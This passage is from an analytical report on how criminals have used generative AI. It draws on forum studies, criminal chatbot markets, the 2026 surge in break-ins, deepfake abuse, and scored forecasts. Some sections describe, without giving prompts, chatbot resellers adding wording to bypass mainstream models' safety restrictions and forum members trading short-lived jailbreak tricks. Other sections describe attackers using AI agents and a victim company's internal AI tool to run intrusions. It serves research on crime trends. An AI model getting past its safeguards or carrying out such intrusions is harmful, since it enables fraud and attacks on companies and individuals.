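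They also had a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted programming, and it chose 2,603, or 2.7% of the total. The random samples turned up other uses that were far more common and that this selection missed, so anyone who read only the selected threads would have wrongly concluded that criminals mainly used AI to write code.

Most of those uses were in schemes that earned very little per attempt and already relied on software. In search-ranking fraud, people fill websites with junk, push them up Google's results and earn advertising money from the visits. Language models let them produce hundreds of pages from a list of names and addresses. But Google also began answering searches with its own AI summaries, and many people began asking chatbots instead of searching. Income per page fell, so the fraudsters made more pages. Other members sold AI-written ebooks or ran networks of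 fake social media accounts. Many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

Romance scammers used AI to write messages, make pictures and clone voices. In early 2025, one poster described answering customers with cloned-voice messages and, in rare cases, live face-swapped video. Others complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead, and that the remaining customers had become suspicious. Some thought a real person could charge more than before, because everyone else was using software.

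Beginners got little out of AI. Forum members who could already program said it saved them time, but newcomers couldn't recognize or fix its mistakes. Members began widely using Claude for programming in January 2026, about when legitimate developers did, yet newcomers still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful. Members often announced a finished product built with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

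The timing of the discussions gives a rough order. The number of threads about voice cloning and about AI text in search rankings stayed steady throughout. Threads about writing articles automatically jumped soon after ChatGPT's release. A few months later, members began to discuss reselling OpenAI credits and getting around chatbots' safety restrictions. Discussion of coding assistants came later still.

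The number of threads is an ambiguous measure, though. Discussion of automatic article writing peaked early and then fell steadily. Hughes and colleagues suspect that members had less to ask once their methods worked, but interest would also have fallen if the methods had failed. They favour the first explanation because people were still comparing notes on AI-filled websites in 2024.

The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it can't describe closed gangs, scam compounds or state hackers. Forum members who found something profitable may also have kept quiet. The researchers reply that profitable methods have usually led to a trade in tools and guides on these forums, and they found almost none for AI agents that could run servers, manage botnets or cash out. This is good evidence about ordinary forum members, but it reveals little about professionals.

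Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, which included more exclusive forums that vet their members. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums for its customers. They searched posts from January to July 2025, found 12,707 threads, and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 21 forums. The most common subject was how to misuse ordinary AI products. About a sixth of the discussion expressed doubts, including the fear that AI companies would pass conversations to the police.

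Posters had more promising ideas for fraud, such as software that phones victims, than for malicious code. Dupont and colleagues concluded that AI use was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". A more alarming result could have helped Flare sell more of its services, which makes this one easier to believe. However, the sample ends a month before Anthropic described the extortionist who used Claude Code against 17 organizations.

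### Chatbots for sale

Some of the first businesses built on AI crime sold chatbots to other criminals. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found 14 such services in a search of nine underground marketplaces and forums. The earliest appeared in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Most charged between $65 and $199 a month for a chatbot that would write malicious code, scam emails or both. The paper also found 198 similar projects that were open to the public.

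Few of the sellers had built their own model. Some passed customers' requests to a mainstream model, adding wording to get around its safety restrictions, and others ran an openly available model that had no such restrictions.

The best-known service, WormGPT, took more than $28,000 in two months. At €109 a month, that is about 235 monthly payments. It isn't clear that every customer received anything. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never got access to any of them, and forum users reported similar experiences. A few rival services did produce working malicious code that antivirus software didn't detect, and one wrote emails that got past a spam filter.

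One group of developers admitted in 2024 that their much-publicized product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". By then, interest in such services had started to fall on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. Members turned to tricking mainstream chatbots instead, but from late 2024 they complained that each trick worked for only a few days or a week. Dupont and colleagues still found 27 criminal AI products under discussion in 2025, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams.

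Adding WormGPT's $28,000 to fraud victims' losses would count some of the same money twice, because the buyers were other criminals. The market saturated quickly because the sellers offered little that customers couldn't get from an ordinary chatbot, and anyone could copy them.

### The jump after ChatGPT's release

Another approach is to look for a change in the amount of crime. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, compared reports of online abuse before and after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They fitted this equation:

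**weekly reports = starting level + trend × weeks + jump + change in trend × weeks since release**

The first two terms describe the trend in reports before the release date. The jump is the sudden change on that date, and the last term allows reports to rise faster or slower afterwards.

They applied it to two websites. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses linked to malicious activity, and the data covered 464 million reports between January 2022 and October 2023. The estimated jump was 1.12 million reports a week, about 24% above the level the earlier trend implied. Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, had a jump of about 722 reports a week, or roughly 76%. The trend in scam reports also steepened after the release, while the trend in reports of malicious addresses flattened slightly, though the flattening could be due to chance.

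The statistics support a rise at around that time, but they can't show that ChatGPT caused it. In the equation, any lasting change near the release date counts as an effect of the release. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, 19 days before the release, which gave its customers a new reason to report their losses and fraudsters a new group of people to target. Reports would also rise if a website gained users or connected more automated sensors, even if crime stayed level.

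The timing of the rise is another reason for doubt. Criminals on the forums took a few months to start discussing ways around ChatGPT's restrictions, so an effect that began in the week of its release would be surprisingly early.

Luu and Samuel repeated the analysis with a different kind of time-series model and accounted for the price of Bitcoin, and still found the jumps. Two other tests would be more informative. One is to rerun the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in, say, August 2022 and see whether an equally large jump appears. The other is to compare the reports with those of a crime that a chatbot can't help with. If reports of that crime also rose in December 2022, something else probably caused at least part of the increase.

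### October 2026

The forum data stop in July 2026. In October, many companies that investigate break-ins saw a sharp rise in work, and people in the industry began calling the month "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. Most reported large increases, many of them between 30% and 100%. The table uses figures from Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which carried the Reuters article.

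| Company | What it counted | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers | Fivefold | Not given |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Threefold | Not given |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Threefold | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double | Average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Incidents | +72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | About +67% | October 2025 or a similar period |
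| LevelBlue | Incidents | +60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | +41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | +27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | None | October 2025 |

The largest increases are in calls and requests for help, which can rise faster than attacks. On October 29, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year, and those companies presumably called its competitors. If each victim has to call three firms to find one with free staff, requests triple even if the number of attacks stays the same. Publicity also leads companies to ask for help with problems they would otherwise have ignored. Counts of incidents that firms handled are more reliable, and most of those rose too.

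Rapid7 saw 41% more incidents but no increase in severe ones. One of its vice presidents said incidents had been rising all year, and he was wary of the idea that hackers using AI were overwhelming defenders. Sophos counted no more cases than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, so each case took longer. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to make small targets worth attacking, but there is no sign of that yet at Huntress, which mostly protects small businesses and whose count stayed flat.

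Firms blamed freely available AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. That is plausible, but a count of break-ins doesn't show how the attackers worked. AI may also have contributed indirectly. On October 21, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Once a flaw is public, criminals can exploit it with ordinary tools.

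The most interesting evidence is a single anecdote from Sygnia's chief executive. A ransomware gang broke into an American company, and when the company agreed to pay and tried to do so, the gang answered, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

Suppose a gang breaks into 20 companies a month and has enough staff to negotiate with all of them. If 15% pay $150,000 each, the gang earns $450,000. If AI then triples its break-ins to 60 but the staff can still negotiate with only 20, the gang earns the same $450,000 unless it can pick out the victims who will pay more. Rapid7's figures would make sense if many gangs were in this position, making far more intrusions but lacking the time to turn more of them into serious attacks. Better defences could produce the same pattern by stopping intrusions earlier.

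The shortage of negotiators isn't new, since Cl0p seemed to have the same problem after its MOVEit thefts. If AI has made break-ins easier, more gangs probably have that problem now. Some posters in Dupont and colleagues' sample were already discussing AI agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. A gang that used one could handle far more victims, but it could lose ransoms through the agent's mistakes.

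### The theft from Binance

The largest theft of that month, and the hardest to classify, came on October 29, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted a commentator who took the theft as the start of a wave of AI attacks. Binance didn't publish its own account until November 3.

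That account, reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), describes five months of mostly familiar work by the hackers. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer who was looking for a job. He had several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test containing malware.

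On October 20, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on its wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets, taking 233 million units of the currency XRP in the first four minutes.

The AI that Binance describes belonged to the victim and helped the hackers with one stage of a long intrusion. Binance's account doesn't establish whether they could have managed without it, and it isn't known whether they also used AI of their own. The headline of Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) is more definite than its summary, which reports a belief among security experts that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, and North Korea denies it.

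Including the Binance case could distort a forecast. The FBI recorded $893 million of losses in complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, and adding Binance would make that figure eight times as large. It seems better to leave the case out of any total for AI-driven crime and record it as an early example of criminals exploiting a company's internal AI. Hughes and colleagues had listed internal AI as a possible new target but found no practical discussion of exploiting it on the forums. They expected this kind of innovation to come from well-funded state hackers.

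The hackers still had to launder the money. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that they were converting most of it into Ethereum and that the FBI urged exchanges to block their addresses. By November 3, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen money.

### Why the measures disagree

In a survey by the security company Semperis, 84% of victims reported that their attackers had used AI. About 2% of complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI. The forum studies found little effect on hacking, but most firms in the Reuters survey reported a large rise. These results can all be accurate because the sources measured different things.

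Criminals can use AI in an attack without depending on it. Suppose they carry out 1,000 attacks a year and start using chatbots to tidy up their emails in 840 of them. If all 1,000 attacks would have happened anyway, AI has added no crime, even though criminals used it in 84% of attacks. Suppose instead that criminals carry out those 1,000 attacks without AI, but AI makes 400 new ones possible. They then use AI in only 29% of attacks, although the number of attacks has risen by 40%. A survey like Semperis's would make the first situation look far more serious.

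Victims also have to guess whether an attacker used AI. A survey about AI prompts people to consider it, while someone who complains to the FBI has to think of mentioning it. Criminals probably use AI somewhere in well over 2% of attacks, and the true share may be close to Semperis's 84%. But that figure is an estimate of what victims believe, and Semperis sells protection against such attacks.

A similar figure has already misled people. Dupont and colleagues write that a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management put the share of ransomware that used AI at 80%, and that experienced security professionals quickly debunked the figure.

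The forum studies have the opposite bias. They cover many ordinary offenders but few professionals, who are the most likely to have caused a sudden rise in break-ins. Their data also ended too early to include October. Incident counts from security firms come closest to measuring a change in crime, as long as the firm counts the same thing each year. Like the surveys, these counts can't separate AI from other causes.

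### Misuse that profit doesn't explain

One of the oldest common misuses of generative AI was making pornography of people without their consent, which had little to do with money. In late 2017, a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Reddit banned the forum for these videos within months, but the software had already spread. In 2019, about three years before ChatGPT, the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as nonconsensual pornography.

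Making fake sexual images then became easier. In the spring of 2023, a member of one of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied offered to turn a photograph of any woman into a nude image for $1, or ten for $8. In January 2024, sexual fakes of Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the company blocked some searches for her name. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, could make sexualized images of real people with very few restrictions, which led to calls to ban X.

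Hughes and colleagues find the $1 service encouraging. People wouldn't have paid for something they could easily do themselves, so the restrictions on mainstream tools must have been keeping some of them out. They suggest that the price of such images could measure how well restrictions work. By that measure, Grok removed the barrier for anyone with an account.

Even 5,000 pictures would have earned the seller no more than $5,000, and the harm to the women in them is unrelated to that sum. People who made the images for themselves had no money to collect, so this misuse could spread as soon as the software was good enough and easy to get.

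It is also the clearest exception to the finding that AI did little for beginners. Making a convincing fake used to take skill, but now a one-sentence prompt is enough. The research shows this only in part, because Dupont and colleagues left out threads about sexual images. Most of those threads came from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to their question about cybercrime. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it excluded a use that unskilled people had taken up readily. Totals of financial losses also fail to capture it, since most victims lose no money.

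Political deception with AI also began before ChatGPT. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news website in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was clumsy, and Zelensky denied it almost immediately. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody knows whether the recording changed the result.

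In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary. The political consultant behind the call had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million.

These cases show that the tools were good enough and cheap enough early on, but not when political deception with AI became routine or how much it achieves. Political operatives have no reason to advertise on a criminal marketplace, and voters who believe a fake don't know there is anything to report. Incidents get attention mainly when someone exposes them, so the successful ones may be missing from the record.

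### The order and the rule

The table combines this evidence with the earlier histories. The dates are approximate, and "routine" here means that many people were doing it regularly, whether or not they made much money.

| Misuse | First clear sign | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | 2017 | By 2019 |
| AI-written pages for search-ranking fraud | By late 2022 | 2023 |
| Sale of criminal chatbots | April 2023 | Briefly, in 2023 |
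| Chatbots that help fraudsters write to victims | 2023 | By late 2024 |
| Resale of stolen access to AI models | 2024 | By January 2026 |
| AI coding help for experienced offenders | 2023 | Early 2026 |
| Break-ins carried out largely by AI | 2025 | Possibly October 2026 |
| Cloned voices and faces in payment fraud | 2019 | Unclear |
| Political deception | 2022 | Unclear |
| Theft through AI agents that can spend money | None in the forum studies | Not by July 2026 |

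Every profitable scheme that became routine used an existing payment channel, such as advertising networks, PayPal or cryptocurrency. The one scheme that depends on a new channel hasn't started. This agrees with the ordering rule but is only a weak test of it. Hughes and colleagues point out that most companies hadn't yet managed to put AI agents fully in charge of anything, and they expect criminal markets to appear once companies do.

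The rule doesn't explain the order of the other schemes, which all needed only better or cheaper inputs. The harm a mistake does to the scheme seems to explain more of it. A badly written web page barely hurts a search-ranking fraudster, because he has hundreds of others. A clumsy message may lose a romance scammer one victim. A fault in malicious code can ruin a whole attack, as happened when JADEPUFFER's agent failed to save the key that would have unlocked its victim's files. Criminals first used AI for work where mistakes did little harm, and used it for riskier work only when the models became more reliable.

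That explanation comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on new ones. Two cases in the table fit it badly. Criminals have had cloned voices since 2019 and still don't commonly use them in payment fraud. Resale of stolen access never depended on AI making few mistakes, since the thief only has to deliver the access his customers would otherwise buy elsewhere.

If the cost of mistakes matters, extortion gangs will probably hand break-ins to AI well before negotiations. An agent that fails to get into one company can try the next, but one that offends or misleads a victim who was ready to pay may lose the gang $150,000. A gang too busy to collect every payment has the strongest reason to take that risk early.

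## Published forecasts and what happened

Two cryptographers described ransomware in 1996, 17 years before it became a large business. In 2018, several security companies reported that criminals were abandoning it, but victims paid almost $1 billion in ransoms in 2021. Forecasts can go wrong in several ways, so it helps to decide how to score them before looking at the results.

### Rules for scoring

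To score a forecast, we need to know what the forecaster claimed, how specific the claim was, and when it was supposed to come true. A forecast that criminals will steal $1 billion with cloned voices by the end of 2027 could be wrong about the method, the amount or the date, so it deserves more credit if it comes true than a forecast that criminals will use AI, which is almost certain to come true.

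It also matters whether the forecaster's reason was right. A forecaster might correctly predict that a fraud will decline, but expect arrests to cause the decline when the gangs actually leave for something that pays better. Her forecast was right by luck, and the same reasoning will probably mislead her next time.

For forecasts that carry probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its common form, the score for one event is:

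**score = (probability − outcome)²**

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that criminals will resell stolen AI accounts within two years, 60% that they will use cloned voices in payment fraud, and 30% that they will let AI negotiate ransoms. If the first two happen and the third doesn't, her scores are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.09, an average of about 0.10. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

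The formula squares the error, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A 95% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.90, while a 60% forecast scores 0.36. But a forecaster can also get an excellent score by choosing easy questions. A 99% forecast that fraud will continue next year, for example, would score almost perfectly. A fair test compares the forecaster's score with that of a simple rule, such as "last year's trend will continue", applied to the same questions.

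Few published forecasts about crime contain a number. Most use words like "could" and "may", which no outcome can contradict. British government intelligence assessments are a partial exception, because they use a standard scale in which "unlikely" means about 25% to 35% and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

### Extortion by encryption

Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, described how a criminal could lock a victim's files so that only the criminal could unlock them, then charge for doing so. They built a working example and tested it under precautions. They pointed out that a victim with a recent backup wouldn't need to pay, and backups did become companies' main defence against ransomware.

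They were less clear about how the criminal would get paid. In their account, the victim phones the criminal, whose number appears on the screen, and agrees to "a suitable ransom". They didn't explain how the criminal could collect it without being caught, the problem that held ransomware back for years. They did write that a variant of the attack could cost people dollars "if electronic money is implemented", but they were imagining a program that would lock up the victim's own electronic money until he handed over half of it.

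More than twenty years later, in another article titled *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (2017) wrote that they had described the exact business model of modern ransomware, including the extortion of electronic money, which criminals now do with Bitcoin. They had correctly described locking victims' data and demanding a ransom, but they overstated how well they had foreseen payment. In 1996 they had treated electronic money mainly as something to take hostage, whereas it mattered to ransomware as a way for victims to pay.

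Young and Yung gave no date for their forecast, so its score depends on when someone checks it. It would have looked wrong after five years, but it looked prescient after 17, when CryptoLocker appeared. In between, they lectured on the threat, and some listeners told them that no victim would ever pay. A reviewer of their 2004 book thought it had "little practical use" for people who studied malicious software seriously. The sceptics were nearly right about their own time, when most people had no convenient way to send a ransom, but they wrongly assumed that this would last.

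### Hijacked routers

In January 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier published *The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure — And Often Unpatchable* in Wired. He argued that nobody involved in making home routers and other cheap internet-connected devices had a reason to fix their software after the sale. The chipmaker earned little on each chip, and the company whose name was on the box often hadn't designed what was inside. He expected a disaster once hackers noticed that "it's easier to hack routers than computers".

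In the autumn of 2016, less than three years later, the operators of Mirai hijacked hundreds of thousands of routers, cameras and video recorders and used them to knock major websites offline. Schneier had given no date beyond a warning to act soon, but he had identified the right devices and cause. He was partly wrong about the method, since he had worried about old, unrepaired software flaws and Mirai mostly relied on unchanged factory passwords.

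He also didn't say how anyone would make money from the devices. Mirai's creators had been attacking game servers, and later used a network of hijacked devices for click fraud. A forecaster in 2014 who knew the history of botnets could have guessed the click fraud, because criminals had been making money that way from hijacked home computers for years.

### The reported death of ransomware

Kaspersky's *Ransomware and malicious crypto miners in 2016-2018* contains an unusually clear forecast that failed. The antivirus company introduced the report as an account of what was "hopefully ransomware's last breath". It wrote that ransomware was "rapidly vanishing" and that cryptocurrency mining was taking its place.

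Kaspersky based this on how many of its customers had encountered each kind of program. From one year to the next, the number who met ransomware fell 30%, from about 2.58 million to 1.81 million, and the number who met mining programs rose 44%, from 1.90 million to 2.74 million. Kaspersky also wrote that attacks by programs that encrypt files had "almost halved", although by its own figures they fell 35%, from 1,152,299 to 751,606.

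Other companies also saw criminals shift from ransomware to cryptomining. CoinDesk reported Skybox Security's finding that mining made up 32% of attacks by mid-2018 and ransomware 8%. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining dethrones ransomware as top threat in 2018* reported Webroot's view that there had been "a massive shift". Hackett's *Where Has All the Ransomware Gone?* (2019) cited IBM figures showing that ransomware attacks fell 45% in 2018 and cryptojacking rose 450%. The article appeared on March 2, 2019, and the browser-mining service Coinhive closed six days later.

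These counts were probably accurate, but they measured attempts, and criminals' income had moved in a different direction. Suppose a gang could attack 1,000 home computers and 3% of the owners would pay $300 each, for a total of $9,000. If it instead breaks into one company that pays $30,000, its income more than triples while the number of victims falls by 99.9%. An antivirus company that counts infected customers would record almost no ransomware.

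Bisson (2018) gave a better interpretation on IBM's own news site in July 2018. He wrote that the shift didn't mean the end of ransomware and pointed to "an evolution toward more targeted attacks against specific organizations and industries". He expected criminals to choose victims with valuable data, such as healthcare companies. Ransoms traced by Chainalysis reached $983 million in 2021. Gangs listed a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to Check Point data reported in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026).

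Bisson and Kaspersky examined the same trend in the same summer. Bisson considered what the criminals wanted, while Kaspersky extrapolated the trend. Mining kept growing for some months, so Kaspersky's forecast would have scored fairly well on a one-year horizon.

### Early forecasts about AI

The best-known early forecast of AI misuse is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others. They considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so the forecast runs to early 2023. They argued, partly on economic grounds, that if AI could do work that needed human labour or skill, attacks would become cheaper and more people could carry them out.

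In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* forecast that the next five years would bring automated messages tailored to each victim, fake video and audio in politics, and software that finds and exploits weaknesses by itself. The first two arrived roughly on time. Hackers broadcast a fake video of Zelensky in March 2022, and members of criminal forums were discussing chatbot-written text within months of ChatGPT's release that November. Automated hacking took longer, with an extortionist using Claude Code against 17 organizations in 2025, at least two years after the forecast period ended.

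Brundage and colleagues also suggested that criminals might automate their conversations with ransomware victims. More than eight years later, a few gangs advertise AI help with negotiations, but there is no good evidence that any gang lets AI negotiate on its own. A mistake in a negotiation can lose the whole ransom, so the forecast may have been right about the technology but wrong about how soon criminals would trust it.

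*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, included no scenario about fake sexual images, although Reddit banned its deepfakes forum that month. The report sorted threats into digital, physical and political security, and an attack by one private person on another doesn't fit easily into any of these.

At a workshop run by researchers at University College London, 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government rated possible AI crimes. Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues published the results as *AI-enabled future crime* (2020). Looking about 15 years ahead, participants judged each crime on the harm to victims, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. Six crimes ranked in the top group.

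| Crime rated as most worrying | Record to December 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with fake audio and video | Routine face-swapping in scam compounds, a $25.6 million theft from Arup, and widespread sexual images | Happened |
| Driverless vehicles used as weapons | No well-known case | Not yet |
| Phishing tailored to each target | Fraudsters routinely use chatbots to write to victims | Happened |
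| Disrupting systems that AI controls | JADEPUFFER's operator wrote a program to attack companies' AI models | Barely begun |
| Large-scale blackmail | FulcrumSec used AI to find damaging material in companies' files, but nobody has documented mass blackmail of individuals | Partly |
| AI-written fake news | Easy and cheap to make, with unknown effects | Happened |

Three of the six crimes in the forecast have clearly happened, and the forecast has about nine years left to run. Those three needed only believable text, sound or pictures. The other three also require physical equipment, access to someone else's systems, or a way of collecting payment from many frightened people.

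The workshop could put a very harmful crime in the top group even if it was a long way off, so the rating was not meant to predict which crimes would come first. Terrorism with a driverless car probably reached the top group for this reason. Still, the workshop put cyberattacks that use machine learning in the middle group, below driverless vehicles. If AI agents caused much of the rise in break-ins in October 2026, that rating was too low.

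Europol, the European Union's police agency, wrote *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2020) with UNICRI, a United Nations crime research institute, and the security company Trend Micro. They looked at what criminals were already doing and asked which parts AI could improve. They expected AI to help criminals deceive people persuasively on a large scale, search documents for valuable information using malware, choose ransomware targets, fool voice and image checks, and find blind spots in the rules that detect attacks.

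The first of these is now routine. FulcrumSec appears to use AI to search stolen documents, as did the extortionist in Anthropic's report. So Europol and its partners anticipated one of the more promising uses of AI in extortion about five years before anyone documented it, but they didn't say when it would happen or how much difference it would make.

### Britain's two assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published more testable forecasts. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mostly by improving methods that criminals already used. It thought that novices would benefit, but that only well-resourced attackers could use AI in more advanced ways, and that they were unlikely to do so before 2025.

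The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase cyberattacks. Ransomware gangs claimed 40% to 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but nobody has shown that AI caused the increase. If the forecast is counted as correct anyway, and "almost certainly" means 95%, its Brier score is 0.0025, where 0 is perfect. A forecaster who gave a 95% chance that attacks would keep rising, without mentioning AI, would have scored just as well.

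The prediction about novices came true late, if at all. Studies of criminal forums found that beginners got little from AI up to early 2026, when the two years ended. By November 2026, the FBI was warning about ARTEX, a free program in which a language model runs many stages of a break-in. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the notice, in which the FBI says that criminals have used ARTEX since at least August and that it lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many complex targets at once. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

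The NCSC published its second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. It judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely in that period and that skilled people would have to stay involved. At 30%, the middle of the range for "unlikely", the forecast scores 0.09 if no such attack happens and 0.49 if one does. The title leaves it unclear whether the period ends at the start or the end of 2027, so the deadline could be a few weeks away or more than a year away.

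The first half of that judgement has narrowly held so far. On December 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which describes AI tools that automate stages of an attack. Four days later, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described attacks that were "largely automated". ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI of any kind.) Neither agency describes an advanced attack in which no person chose the target or supervised.

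The second half of the forecast looks worse. If the FBI is right that people with little expertise can run these attacks, they don't always require skilled people. However, the FBI's examples may not all be the work of novices, and its notice doesn't give the number that were.

CISA's findings also support the older of the two forecasts. The agency found that the tools let attackers work faster and hit more organizations, but didn't change their methods or the weaknesses they exploited. That is close to what the NCSC had predicted almost three years earlier.

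### RUSI and the autumn of 2026

In RUSI's commentary, Lyne and MacColl predicted that extortion gangs would keep adopting AI gradually. They thought gangs would experiment with AI agents but considered wide adoption "unlikely unless existing methods significantly decrease in profitability". They wrote this after seeing the first JADEPUFFER attack, and the wave of ARTEX attacks came within months.

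By November, CISA had responded to many incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and companies that run critical infrastructure. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to the notice in the Salina Post. Some of these probably belong to legitimate security testers, and other panels are presumably hidden. The original developer removed the program in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

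The FBI's examples include attacks for money on South Korean financial institutions, in which intruders took personal information about some 67,000 people. In its notice, the FBI doesn't mention ransom payments or say how many of the users belong to established extortion gangs. RUSI's forecast was about those gangs, so the ARTEX attacks are evidence against it only to the extent that the gangs took part.

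The forecast's condition is harder to assess, because Lyne and MacColl never said how large a fall in payments would count as significant. Akira's traced payments fell by almost 80% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and Qilin's fell by about a quarter. If those falls were significant, gangs that adopted AI agents in the autumn did so when Lyne and MacColl's theory implied they would. If they weren't, wide adoption would prove the forecast wrong.

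The most recent payment figures could support an argument that extortion was becoming either more or less profitable. For the third quarter, Davison gives a median ransom of $400,000, up 167% on the previous quarter, but an average of slightly more than $1 million, down 45%. The typical victim who paid was paying much more, but there were fewer very large payments. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same Check Point data.

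Lyne and MacColl's reasoning has held up better than their forecast of adoption. They argued that gangs already had enough victims, so an AI that produced more wouldn't change much. In October, one gang was too busy to take a ransom that a company was trying to pay, and Rapid7 saw more incidents but no more severe ones. Ransom totals for the last quarter of 2026 will be the decisive evidence. If they rise roughly in line with break-ins, gangs were short of victims.

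According to Davison, 117 gangs listed victims in the third quarter, up from 91, and 42 of them did so for the first time. The ten largest gangs accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. These changes could be due to newcomers using AI, as the NCSC predicted, or to the break-up of large gangs.

### The $10.5 trillion forecast

Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company, predicted in 2020 that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. This is probably the most widely repeated forecast of cybercrime's scale. The company started from an estimate of $6 trillion for 2021 and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives 6 × 1.15⁴, or about $10.5 trillion, for 2025. Any error in the $6 trillion estimate therefore carries through to the forecast.

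The sum would be about 9% of the world's annual output. It covers many costs, including stolen money, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 27 estimates of the annual damage. They ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The review notes that security vendors' figures may be too high because vendors gain from them, and that other estimates use questionable methods. Its own estimate combines three sources:

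| Cost | Source | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | A US academic survey, scaled to the world | About $200 billion |
| Businesses' losses and response costs | A British government survey, scaled to the world | About $200 billion |
| Extra spending on defence | Global spending on cybersecurity | About $100 billion |
| Total | | About $500 billion |

The 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Cybersecurity Ventures' figure is 21 times the central estimate and more than ten times the top of the interval.

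The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the review leaves out intellectual property and reputation. For both to be right, the costs it leaves out would have to come to about $10 trillion, or 20 times the costs it includes, which is hard to believe. But scaling up two rich countries' surveys assumes that losses elsewhere are a similar share of the economy, and they could be higher or lower.

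Cybersecurity Ventures may have forecast the growth of cybercrime better than its total cost. Losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $20.9 billion in 2025, about 32% a year, more than twice the 15% the company assumed. Some of that increase must come from people reporting more, but a forecaster could still reasonably believe that cybercrime grew faster than 15% a year and cost far less than the company's figure of $10.5 trillion.

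This uncertainty makes it hard to measure the effect of AI. The review calculates that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add about $100 billion a year, enough to reach the damage thresholds at which some AI companies say they would take extra precautions. But its interval for the total is $900 billion wide, so estimating the total again would not detect such a rise. Repeating the same survey each year would detect changes better, because scaling errors would mostly cancel out between years, but it still wouldn't show which losses depended on AI.

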